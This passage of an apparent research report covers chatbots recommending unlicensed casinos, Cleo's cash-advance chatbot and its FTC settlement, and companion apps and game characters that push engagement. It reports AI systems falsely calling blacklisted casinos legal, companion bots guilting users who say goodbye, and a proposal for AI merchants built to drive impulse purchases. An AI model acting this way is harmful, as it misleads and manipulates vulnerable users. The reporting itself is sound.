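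The wider test covered seven chatbots, adding Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Le Chat, in ten European countries, including the UK, Germany, France, Spain, Poland, Austria and Greece. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports that journalists spent two weeks entering prompts in the national languages. In three quarters of replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no European licence.

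Some prompts were requests for casinos that skip identity checks or fall outside a self-exclusion scheme. A person who asks for that is already looking for an unlicensed casino, and the chatbot makes the search easier. Other prompts were requests only for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT answered one of these with ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Someone who asked that question might have been content with a legal casino and might not have known that the list contained none.

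The three-quarters figure combines both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary question leads to an illegal casino. The journalists chose their prompts to find failures. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question, so a single reply is weak evidence about any one product. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators, but all seven chatbots recommended casinos that could fall outside GamStop when the reporters asked for them directly. The test involved no real gamblers, so it can't show whether anyone lost money after such an answer.

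### Later tests with newer models

A Dutch study repeated the exercise between August and September 2026. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers at XY Legal Solutions put Dutch-language consumer questions to ten chat and search assistants, including all seven from the March test. The researchers checked every operator the assistants named against the public register of the Dutch gambling regulator, the KSA.

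*Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports that all ten assistants named at least one unlicensed operator, and that eight did so in response to a neutral or leading consumer question. Four needed only one question. In one series of prompts, five assistants refused at first and then gave names. Copilot, Le Chat and Gemini also implied that unlicensed brands were legal. Copilot produced a "Top 50 legal casinos" list that included unlicensed operators, and said that every casino on it was connected to Cruks, the Dutch self-exclusion register. A person who had joined Cruks, or was thinking of joining, could rely on that statement and have no protection at the unlicensed casinos.

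Many people would not notice that a casino recommended by a chatbot was unlicensed. Evans (2026) reports in *Four in ten unlicensed gambling users skip licence checks, BetBlocker survey finds* that nearly four in ten users of unlicensed sites had not checked for a licence from Britain's Gambling Commission.

The Dutch result sounds worse than the March one partly because "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet. A chatbot that names an unlicensed site in only 5% of its answers has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 answers (1 − 0.95²⁰). The study's publisher, Keurmerk Verantwoorde Affiliates (KVA), certifies affiliate marketers, who may lose business to chatbots. It described its own sample as indicative. KVA's commercial interest matters less than it would for a claim that was harder to check, because anyone can look up the named operators in the register. The study is good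 evidence that the problem persisted in September, but it can't show whether it had become less common.

In an academic test from October 2026, *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) told five chatbots that the user lived in Austin, wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race, and needed the odds and a place to bet. Betting on elections is a misdemeanour in Texas. They ran the test ten times on each chatbot, which makes its rates easier to interpret, and used free accounts with no history. The models included GPT 5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

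In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In 37 runs, it presented the site as a lawful way to bet, sometimes with a caveat. These sites operate under federal rules and are not illegal casinos, but courts disagree about whether those rules override state gambling law. The trades may therefore be legal, but most of the chatbots presented a disputed position as if a customer could rely on it.

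### Why the chatbots do this

Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, attributes the recommendations to training data. He told Investigate Europe that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages to capture search traffic, and that models trained on those pages learn to imitate advertising. The replies fit this explanation. For example, Gemini told Austrian users that people had used casinos without local licences "for years without any problems", which reads like marketing copy.

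But a chatbot that searches the web could also pick up such language from a page it has just retrieved. Microsoft said that Copilot uses information from various websites. Ordinary search has a similar problem. In September, KVA warned about Google's autocomplete and unpaid results, according to SoloAzar's *KVA Warns Google Search Suggestions May Direct Dutch Users* (2026). Running the same prompts with web search switched on and off would show how much of the language comes from training and how much from retrieved pages. The remedy depends on the source, because a company can filter search results today but may have to retrain a model to change what it has learned.

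Pages that promote casinos can be hard to filter out. *UK gambling researchers impersonated to promote online casinos* (Evans, 2026) describes an investigation that found gambling websites using the identities of at least seven UK researchers. Software that gave more weight to pages by recognised experts could have ranked these websites' pages highly.

Another explanation is that chatbots treat a request for a casino as an ordinary shopping question. The best evidence is the Texas test. Before each run, Prem and Kshirsagar asked in a separate chat whether betting on elections was legal in Texas, and every chatbot mentioned the ban every time. When the user asked where to bet, fewer than half of the answers mentioned it. The chatbots could state the rule, so missing knowledge can't explain the omissions.

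Commercial partnerships may partly explain these referrals. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two prediction markets that came up repeatedly, have announced deals that put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. However, Prem and Kshirsagar list no such deal for ChatGPT or Claude. The chatbots sent users to a betting venue in all but two of the 50 runs, so ChatGPT and Claude must have done so in at least 18 of their 20.

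The evidence is weakest for the idea that chatbots give less weight to warnings as a conversation goes on. A CNET reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both gave tips without acknowledging the problem. In Tulane University's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025), Yumei He, who teaches management science there, suggests that the repeated betting prompts had outweighed the one about addiction: "You're diluting the safety keyword." This is plausible, but one reporter's conversations can't establish it. A test would need to vary the number of betting questions before and after the disclosure and count how often the chatbot's replies still reflected it.

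### Answers to people with gambling problems

*Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* tested chatbots on questions about problem gambling more systematically than the CNET reporter had. The researchers wrote nine prompts based on a standard questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, and gave them to GPT-4o and to Llama 3.1, the model behind Meta AI at the time.

Twenty-three gambling treatment professionals, with more than 17,000 hours of treatment experience between them, then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. For each prompt they wrote their own reply, picked the better of the two LLM answers and explained their choice. Llama got more votes on seven of the nine prompts, but *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* describes the preference as slight.

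The comments are more useful than the votes, because the preferred answer can still be bad. The professionals found strengths in both models' answers, but they also found that some encouraged continued gambling, were too long, or used wording that a reader could easily misunderstand. Length matters because a person in distress may stop reading before the phone number at the end.

None of the study's raters were gamblers, and both models have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The nine prompts also made the problem fairly clear. Someone who has been chasing losses all night may ask only for a casino with fast payouts, which gives the chatbot much less evidence of a problem. A chatbot that scored well on the nine prompts could still respond badly to that person.

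### When the model is the gambler

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs $100 each and let them place bets themselves in a simulated slot machine game. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning, and a winning bet paid three times the stake. A dollar bet therefore returned 90 cents on average, so the best choice was not to play. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose its own stake, from $5 to $100, in the rest.

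The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% when they chose their own stakes. When they chose their stakes, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58% on average after a loss. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10%, only because the same $10 was divided by a smaller balance.

Larger bets alone don't explain the bankruptcies. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at each step:

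| How the stake was set | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model chose once, up to $70, and kept that stake | 5% |
| Model chose again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chose again every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The jump came when the model could change its stake after a loss, which is also when human gamblers start chasing their losses. Some of the gap arose because the model often didn't bet at all when the stake was fixed. In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised their goals as they played.

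Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe a pattern of behaviour and don't claim that the models feel cravings. The experiment is also weak evidence about the advice chatbots give, because the models were managing their own play money and nobody asked them what another person should do. A model might bet recklessly in a simulated game and still tell a user to stop after a night of losses, since that advice is common in its training text. The six models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also small or old by late 2026.

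The results are more relevant to someone who lets an AI agent bet for them. On this evidence, the safest arrangement is for the user to fix the stake so that the agent can't raise it. Telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting.

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled very differently depending on the economic identity researchers gave it, and the risk scores and emotions it reported did not reliably match its bets. A model's confident explanation for a betting tip may likewise reveal little about how it arrived at the tip.

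### How companies and regulators responded

OpenAI told Investigate Europe that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that "in this case, it did so", offering factual information and lawful alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with the ten blacklisted casinos in Greece, unless OpenAI was referring to other prompts. Microsoft said that Copilot has several layers of protection, including automated safety systems and human review. Google did not reply to Investigate Europe, but told the Guardian that Gemini is designed to give helpful information and highlight risks where appropriate. Meta, X, Mistral and Anthropic did not reply to Investigate Europe.

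KVA has asked AI companies to check an operator's status before calling it legal, licensed or connected to Cruks. This seems feasible, at least in countries with a public register of licensed operators. Checking for a licence is also easier than keeping a list of illegal sites, because a blocked casino can return under a new name. If a chatbot named only licensed casinos, any casino it recommended to a self-excluded person would have to turn that person away.

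Britain's Gambling Commission said it takes the issue "very seriously", and a European Commission official said the European Commission was monitoring the systems and would assess whether to follow up. Neither body announced any enforcement.

### A speaker without a licence

Gambling regulators get most of their power from licences. They can fine an operator or revoke its licence if its marketing, or that of the affiliates it pays, breaks the rules. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot has no gambling licence to lose. It may also have no contract with the casino and earn nothing from the recommendation, in which case rules that cover only paid advertising would not apply. The illegal casino benefits, but it is often based overseas and can truthfully deny having requested the recommendation.

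Some laws don't depend on a licence or a payment. In an answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, its official publications service, the Dutch government told parliament that the law prohibits offering, promoting or facilitating illegal gambling. Copilot's list of "legal" casinos looks like promotion in the everyday sense, but a court would have to decide whether a company promotes something when its software generates a recommendation that no employee has seen.

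In Britain, a government spokesperson pointed to the Online Safety Act and said that AI platforms "must protect all users from illegal content", according to CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026). Whether this covers the casino recommendations depends on what counts as illegal content, since text that praises an illegal casino is not necessarily illegal itself. In the European Union, Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament who helped shape the Digital Services Act, argued that regulators could make better use of that law and the AI Act against such risks.

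A Texas law specifically about AI forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" criminal activity. Prem and Kshirsagar leave open whether the chatbots' answers about election betting violate it. Intent would be the main obstacle, because a company that never thought about election betting has hardly aimed to encourage it. The argument for a violation becomes somewhat stronger once researchers have shown the company what its chatbot does and the company leaves it unchanged, but the company could still know about the result without aiming for it.

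These tests did not cover payday loan recommendations, but the same gap could arise there. A lender needs permission to offer credit, while a chatbot that suggests a lender may fall outside the rules for lenders and brokers. In July 2026, a review led by Sheldon Mills of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority recommended that the regulator examine whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under financial regulation, according to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026). Such regulation could apply to a chatbot's operator even if it has no tie to any lender.

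## Cleo: cash advances sold through a chat app

Cleo, a money app with a joking chatbot, provides cash advances itself and charges fees for them, whereas ChatGPT's maker may have no stake in a loan from a lender the chatbot recommends. Barney Hussey-Yeo founded Cleo in London in 2016 and took it to the United States two years later. By December 2024, according to the company, it had 743,000 paying subscribers and revenue of $186 million a year. According to Phoenix Court's *Voices that Matter* (2026), an investor's interview, Hussey-Yeo drew on his experience at the British payday lender Wonga, and Cleo's recurring revenue is $350 million.

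The app connects to a customer's bank account, which gives it access to their wages, bills and current balance. Customers can ask the chatbot what they spent on restaurants last month, or tell it to "roast" them for it. Pettit (2024) explained in *Can we sub in GPT-4 anytime you chat to Cleo?* that they can also request a cash advance or set up a subscription in the same chat.

For several years, Cleo's software sorted each message by what the customer seemed to want and picked one of thousands of replies from a team of writers and comedians. By May 2024 it was using LLMs to interpret questions and write some of the answers. Pettit, then Cleo's head of data science, gave good reasons for not passing everything to GPT-4: it could invent a refund policy or claim to have moved money when it hadn't. Cleo kept fixed replies for some requests.

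The newer version has several specialised AI agents. Cleo says that others work in the background to build a lasting financial profile of each customer, which the chat can draw on. It says the system's memory also tracks goals and "stress signals" across sessions. Cleo could use these signals to hold back an offer or to choose when to make one.

### What a $25 advance costs

Cleo sells three plans, at $5.99, $8.99 and $14.99 a month. The two cheaper ones offer advances of up to $250, with a limit of $100 for first-time users. The most expensive, Builder, offers up to $500 to customers who have at least $750 a month paid directly into Cleo. A same-day transfer costs an extra $3.99 to $14.99, depending on the amount. The slower transfer is free but can take four days. Plus customers can choose a repayment date 3 to 14 days away.

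The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law, and its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against Cleo quotes a customer who borrowed $25, paid $3.99 for speed and was also paying $5.99 for the subscription. If that customer repaid after 14 days, the annual rate would be:

annual rate = fees ÷ advance × 365 ÷ days until repayment

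On a $25 advance repaid after 14 days, the express fee alone amounts to an annual rate of 416% (3.99 ÷ 25 × 365 ÷ 14 = 4.16). Adding a month's subscription brings the fees to $9.98 and the rate to 1,041%. The table repeats the calculation for larger advances. Cleo charges higher express fees on larger advances, so the lower rows show minimum rates.

| Advance, repaid after 14 days | Express fee of $3.99 only | Express fee and one month of Plus |
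|---|---|---|
| $25 | 416% | 1,041% |
| $45 | 231% | 578% |
| $100 | 104% | 260% |

The right-hand column can overstate the cost of a Cleo advance, because the subscription also covers credit monitoring and debt tools, and a customer can take more than one advance a month. Annual rates also look odd for such short loans. Paying $3.99 once to avoid a $30 overdraft fee is a good deal. But a customer who borrowed and repaid $25 every fortnight for a year would pay $103.74 in express fees and $71.88 in subscription fees, a total of $175.62.

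People can get an advance from Cleo for free by requesting one without a subscription and waiting for the free transfer. However, in its app store listing, Cleo tells non-subscribers to email the company to request an advance, whereas subscribers can ask in the app.

### What the FTC alleged

The FTC sued Cleo on 27 March 2025 and announced a settlement the same day. Its complaint makes three main allegations.

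The first concerns the size of the advances. Cleo advertised a "$250 spot" and offered new users "up to $250 in cash advances" in its app. Between March 2023, when Cleo began advertising that figure, and the start of the FTC's investigation, only 0.3% of Plus customers who got an advance received $250. Most received less than $45. Cleo promised Builder customers $500, but only about 0.01% of those who completed the extra steps to qualify received it.

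Customers learned how much they could borrow only after they had chosen a plan, entered their card details and paid. Cleo had already calculated the amount with an AI risk model, but before they paid it told them only that they were "eligible for an advance". One employee asked whether the company could disclose the amount before taking people's money, then added, "now that I've asked this question I will go hide in a bunker".

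Cleo also advertised money "today" or "instantly". Only after subscribing and applying did customers learn that faster delivery cost an extra $3.99 to $9.99 and could still take 24 hours. Most chose it anyway, and at times these fees made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue. One customer who had paid to get $35 immediately wrote that their son needed food that day and they needed gas to go and get it.

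The third allegation was that, until at least late 2023, Cleo did not let customers cancel a subscription in the app while they owed money on an advance, so the monthly fees continued. Its customer service staff told people they couldn't cancel because "you still have an active loan". The staff used the word "loan" even though Cleo describes its advances as based on wages the customer has already earned.

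Cleo called the allegations false. It told PYMNTS (*Cleo AI Settles $17 Million FTC 'Fast Money' Case*) that its advertisements made clear amounts varied with eligibility, that it was open about charging for faster advances, and that customers could cancel without repaying first. Its general counsel, Colin Jones, said the company was confident it would have won in court.

Cleo and the FTC settled, so no court tested either account. The complaint gives Cleo's defence some support, because it reproduces a sign-up screen that shows the range of $20 to $250 in small print at the bottom. But the FTC says that Cleo did not show this text consistently, and the range is of little use to customers when only 0.3% of them get the maximum. That figure is also hard to dispute, since it could only have come from Cleo's own records.

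### The settlement and the refunds

Cleo agreed to pay $17 million. According to the FTC, the order bars Cleo from misleading people about any important term of its advances, including how much they can get and what they will pay. Cleo must also disclose subscription terms clearly, get express consent before charging, and offer a simple way to cancel. The National Law Review adds that customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to sign up.

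That last requirement suits a chat app. Cleo now tells Plus customers to type "cancel" in the chat, which guides them through the process. This could be easier than finding a button, or it could give the chatbot another chance to persuade them to stay.

In October 2026 the FTC began notifying customers about refunds. IBTimes UK's *Cleo AI Refunds* (2026) reports that the agency would send 2,124,796 payments, worth more than $15.8 million, to people who had paid for an instant advance. The average payment is about $7.44, slightly less than twice the cheapest express fee. The $17 million was roughly a month of Cleo's revenue at its December 2024 rate.

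Cleo still advertises advances of up to $250 and gives the range and the first-time limit in a footnote. The share of customers who qualify for $250 may have risen since 2023, so the advertising doesn't show that Cleo is breaking the order. That share is therefore the most useful number Cleo could publish.

### Was the conversation itself the deception?

The FTC based its case on advertisements and sign-up screens. It did not discuss the chatbot's persona or jokes, or ask whether a friendly tone made people more willing to borrow.

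The FTC's complaint mentions automated dialogue once. In March 2021 an employee noticed that Cleo's "auto-replies" promised customers an express payout "within the same day", and asked whether this was wrong, since the money could take 24 hours. The FTC cited the exchange to show that staff knew about the problem. The deception count covers claims made in marketing or selling the advances, and it refers back to the part of the complaint that contains the auto-reply. A false statement in a chat could therefore be part of the violation. But this reply was a fixed text that many customers would have received, much like an advertisement.

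The other technology in the complaint, the risk model, calculated how much to offer and did not involve conversation. The FTC objected to Cleo hiding the result until people had paid, not to the model's use of their bank data. The statements that stopped people cancelling came from customer service representatives, who were apparently human. The case is therefore good evidence that ordinary consumer law can be applied to a company with a chatbot, but it does not settle whether that law covers persuasion by the chatbot itself.

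### Two laws and a sentence written for one person

The FTC relied on two statutes. One, Section 5 of the FTC Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it misleads people through a false statement or an omission about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC accused Cleo only of deception under Section 5.

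The second statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, which covers "negative options", offers where the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The usual example is a subscription that renews until the customer cancels. The seller must clearly disclose all important terms before taking billing details, then get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA also gives the FTC a more direct route to refunds than Section 5 alone.

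Suppose a customer types, "My rent is due tomorrow and I'm $80 short." An LLM could write several replies that no other customer will ever see:

| Reply from the chatbot | How the two laws might apply |
|---|---|
| "You'll have $80 in five minutes", when the customer's limit is $40 | Deceptive under Section 5, as a false claim about amount and probably speed |
| "Express is how you get an advance", with no mention of the free transfer | Possibly deceptive, because it leaves out a cheaper choice |
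| "Rent comes first. Want me to send $80 now for $3.99?", when all of this is true | Probably lawful under Section 5, unless the FTC could prove unfairness |
| "Join Plus and we'll sort it out", followed by a request for card details | ROSCA requires the subscription terms before the card details |

The first reply is an easy legal case, but the FTC would need a customer complaint or access to the logs to find it. The FTC would then want to show a pattern, as it did when it alleged misrepresentations "in numerous instances". An LLM might word the same false promise in many different ways, so a search for one phrase would miss most of them.

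The second reply depends on the rest of the conversation. The FTC judges the overall impression a message leaves, and it argued that a pale footnote about express fees could not correct Cleo's promise of instant money. In a chat, the equivalent of the footnote might be a sentence the customer read three weeks earlier. Advertisements offer little guidance on whether that sentence still corrects the impression.

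The third reply can be entirely true, so a ban on deception would probably not cover it, or most of the tactics in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. Unfairness fits better, and small losses can count as substantial harm when they fall on many people. Cleo could answer that the customer was free to choose the slower transfer, though that answer is weaker when rent is due the next day and the free transfer takes four days.

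ROSCA's requirements apply mainly at sign-up. An existing subscriber has already seen the terms and provided a card number, so the chatbot can suggest repeated advances without triggering those requirements again. If the customer agrees to each express fee separately, the company is not treating silence as consent.

### The same complaints without a chatbot

The FTC brought similar cases against Cleo's rivals. It claimed that Brigit, another subscription app, falsely promised quick advances of up to $250 and falsely told customers they could cancel at any time, according to Top Class Actions (2026). It also acted against the cash-advance app Dave in 2024. Large advertised sums and hard-to-cancel subscriptions are evidently features of this business, and neither requires a chatbot.

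A third case, against FloatMe, shows how much the FTC's remedies depend on screens. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FloatMe settlement with FTC contains exacting requirements* (2024) explains that customers must accept the subscription separately from the rest of the purchase, on the same screen or page as the disclosures. In a text chat, an app can show a box with the terms and a button. This is harder in a spoken conversation, which Cleo has offered since July 2025, because the customer may not be looking at the phone. The FloatMe order also requires a fair-lending programme, because the FTC had accused the company of discriminating against people whose income came from public benefits. A chatbot that talks differently to different people could also treat them unequally.

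Federal regulators have paid more attention to chatbots' failures than to their use in selling. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending, warned that bank chatbots could give wrong answers, fail to recognise a dispute, or trap customers in loops with no way to reach a person. A chatbot could avoid all of these harms and still talk someone into a cash advance they didn't need.

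The FTC's cash-advance cases have continued after a change of government. The law firm Venable, in *Cleo AI Settles with FTC for $17 Million for Alleged Misleading Practices*, noted that the Cleo settlement was one of the first under the new administration, and the agency was still sending refunds to Brigit's customers in May 2026. This oversight happens after the fact, under general laws, and Cleo's customers began to get their money back more than three years after the $250 advertisements started.

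### An agent that offers the advance first

In February 2026 Cleo launched Autopilot, which plans a customer's finances and suggests or takes actions to keep to the plan. Cleo's *Introducing Autopilot* lists moving money into savings, setting spending limits at particular shops, and preventing overdrafts with cash advances. The software can predict a shortfall, so the chatbot can now suggest an advance before the customer asks "Can you cover me $100?"

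How much Autopilot does on its own is less clear. Cleo (2026) said that Autopilot handles "previously approved decisions automatically", but also that it recommends actions today and will carry them out "tomorrow". Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that users confirm each advance and that Cleo is admitting people gradually from a waitlist. If Autopilot one day took an advance unless the customer objected, Cleo would be treating silence as consent, and ROSCA might apply to every advance.

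Cleo cites its own survey, in which 52% of Americans were open to AI automatically moving money to avoid overdrafts. Moving savings into a current account costs almost nothing, so people who are open to that have not necessarily agreed to borrow with an express fee.

The company says it judges every action by whether it measurably improves the customer's progress towards their plan. That is a better goal than the number of advances sold, provided the calculation includes the fees. Pursuing it would also be a different use of AI in lending from the Chinese debt-collection bot, which spoke to borrowers only once they were late. Sacra reports that Cleo has relaunched in Britain with its chat and roasts but without advances or subscriptions, so it can evidently offer the persona without the loans.

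Cleo's interests could most easily conflict with the customer's over when to offer an advance. Suppose the software predicts on a Friday that a phone bill will leave an account $20 short the following Thursday. If it offers an advance at once, the free transfer should arrive in time, but if it waits until Thursday morning, only the $3.99 transfer will. Both offers could be truthful, and the later one would probably feel more helpful. Nothing public suggests that Cleo delays its offers like this, but its logs would show when the software first predicted each shortfall and when it told the customer.

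## Video games and companion apps: characters that keep people playing and paying

In companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI, the character is the product, whereas Cleo added a joking character to a money app. Companion app companies usually earn more when people stay longer or buy extras, and many of their characters discourage people from leaving. Game companies have also begun to release characters that run on LLMs, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of these characters sells things for real money.

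### Random prizes and invented currencies

Many games earn money by selling items within the game. A loot box is a purchase with random contents, like a pack of trading cards. Game makers often make the most desirable items the rarest, and the chance of getting one can be below 1%, according to *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms*. Some games guarantee a rare item after a certain number of tries. In others, each box has the same odds as the last, but players may keep buying because they mistakenly believe the item must come soon.

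If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, the player will need 100 boxes on average, or $200. About 37% of players will still not have the item after spending $200 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and about 13% will not have it after spending $400.

According to *Better than industry self-regulation*, Europe's age-rating body reports loot boxes in 2–3% of console and PC games, while an independent study found them in 36% of the most-played PC games on the Steam store. These figures could both be right if loot boxes are concentrated in popular games.

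Games often sell loot boxes and other items for a virtual currency, which makes prices harder to judge. An outfit might cost 800 coins when the smallest pack on sale is 1,000 coins for $10. The player pays $10 for an $8 outfit and has 200 coins left, which may be too few to buy anything but enough to make another pack seem worthwhile.

Social casino games offer slots or poker for virtual chips. Players who run out can buy more, but they can only use their winnings to keep playing, not exchange them for money. An ordinary casino pays most stakes back as winnings, whereas a social casino keeps the full price of the chips, less any app store fees.

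### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more symptoms of problem gambling. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* cites a meta-analysis that found a small to moderate correlation of 0.26. Loot box spending therefore statistically accounts for about 7% of the variation in problem gambling scores (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

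Income doesn't explain the link between loot box spending and the risk of gambling harm. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* describes research in which people at the highest risk often spent more on loot boxes than low-risk people with higher incomes.

Researchers disagree about why loot boxes and gambling are linked. Loot boxes might teach people to enjoy gambling, people who already gamble too much might be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsiveness might lead to both. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* cites a study that followed people over time and found that loot box spending predicted who later started gambling and how much they spent. This is better evidence than a single survey because the loot box spending came before the gambling. Impulsiveness could still explain both, for example by leading a teenager to buy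 loot boxes at 15 and bet on sports at 21. A stronger test would check whether fewer players take up gambling after a country or a developer removes loot boxes.

The dispute over causation matters less when deciding whether a character should sell loot boxes. Even if loot boxes never cause problem gambling, people who already have a gambling problem are overrepresented among the biggest buyers, and a persuasive character would be selling to them.

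### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best evidence on characters that hold people's attention comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first tested six popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish). In 200 conversations with each app, an LLM played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said goodbye. The researchers identified six manipulative tactics in the replies, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

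Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none in its 200 replies, so the share across all 1,200 farewells was about 31%. The apps were real products, but the farewells they answered were not from real users. It is unclear whether the companies intended this behaviour or the models learned it in training.

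In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built. They sent a goodbye message and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
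|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People sent an average of 3.6 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" comes from this comparison. The multiple is large mainly because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The reply extended conversations by 82 seconds. Some of the extra messages also reflect ordinary turn-taking, since "one more thing" prompts people to ask "What is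 it?"

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led some people to answer the pushier ones. Expecting to enjoy the conversation didn't explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab their arm. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

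Users' resentment would only partly discourage companies from using these tactics. Readers were much more likely to say they would quit when the character pretended to restrain them or need them, but not when it used the "one more thing" reply. These readers were only imagining using an app, so their answers don't show how regular users feel weeks later.

The experiments measured time and messages, not spending or gambling. Eighty-two seconds is a short time in a chat app but long enough for dozens of bets on a fast online slot. It would take a separate test to show whether a similar message works on a gambler who is about to log off.

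It is also unclear how much money companion apps make from the extra time. According to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked companies how they earn money from user engagement, including through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising.

### AI characters in games

For decades, game characters spoke scripted lines, and players chose their answers from a menu. LLM characters can respond to anything a player says and may remember it in a later session. Irvin, Bhargava and Knox (2026) describe several examples in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*.

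The best-known example is a talking Darth Vader that Epic Games added to *Fortnite* in May 2025. Google's Gemini generated his lines, and software from ElevenLabs turned them into speech. Players soon got him to swear and use slurs. Epic reportedly barred him from discussing V-Bucks, the game's currency, though Insider Gaming's *Fortnite Has Added Darth Vader AI to the Game* attributes its information to leakers rather than Epic.

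In 2026 Epic went further and let outside developers add LLM characters to islands, the games they build inside *Fortnite*. Developers have been able to publish these islands since 30 July (Epic Games, *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30*, 2026). Conversations can trigger events in the game. In an example from Epic Games (2026), a player convinces a character of their worth, and the city gates open. A developer could perhaps use a similar trigger to open a shop.

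| System | Status | Known to sell for real money? |
|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader in *Fortnite* | Released in May 2025 | No, and reportedly barred from discussing V-Bucks |
| LLM characters on *Fortnite* islands | Open to publication since July 2026 | No known example |
| Smart Zoi characters in *inZOI*, a life simulation | In a commercial game | No known example |
| Ubisoft's Teammates | Experiment | No known example |
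| Inworld's AI merchants | Proposal | Selling is the purpose |

The last row comes from *How AI-powered merchants are set to transform gameplay*, a marketing article by Inworld, which sells the technology. It proposes shopkeepers that remember a player's tastes, respond to cues in conversation and make personalised, limited-time offers to encourage "impulse purchases". Inworld also reports that the chief executive of Electronic Arts expects AI to raise spending on small in-game purchases by 10% to 20%. These forecasts are weak evidence because they come from people who would profit from them. A patent on such a character would also be weak evidence, since companies patent many ideas they never use.

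Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) leave some room for characters that sell. Three bans are written specifically for LLM characters, which may not give medical or mental health guidance, play a romantic partner or bypass Epic's safety systems. None of these bans mentions selling or pleading with players to stay, although general rules against misleading players and predatory content also apply. Developers can earn "engagement payouts", so a character that keeps people on a developer's island could be profitable without selling anything.

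Epic has separate rules for purchases. Since December 2025, developers have had to use a function called RestrictDirectPromptsToPurchase if their offers or messages directly prompt players to buy, according to Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026). Developers can easily apply this to a sign that reads "Buy now", but they may not know in advance whether an LLM character will make a sales pitch, because the model generates its lines during play.

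### What regulators required of Epic and HoYoverse

In December 2022, Epic agreed to two settlements with the FTC totaling $520 million, according to Orrick's *6 Top Takeaways from the FTC’s $520 Million Landmark Epic Games Settlements* (2023). One, for $275 million, concerned children's privacy, as well as voice and text chat that was on by default for children and teenagers.

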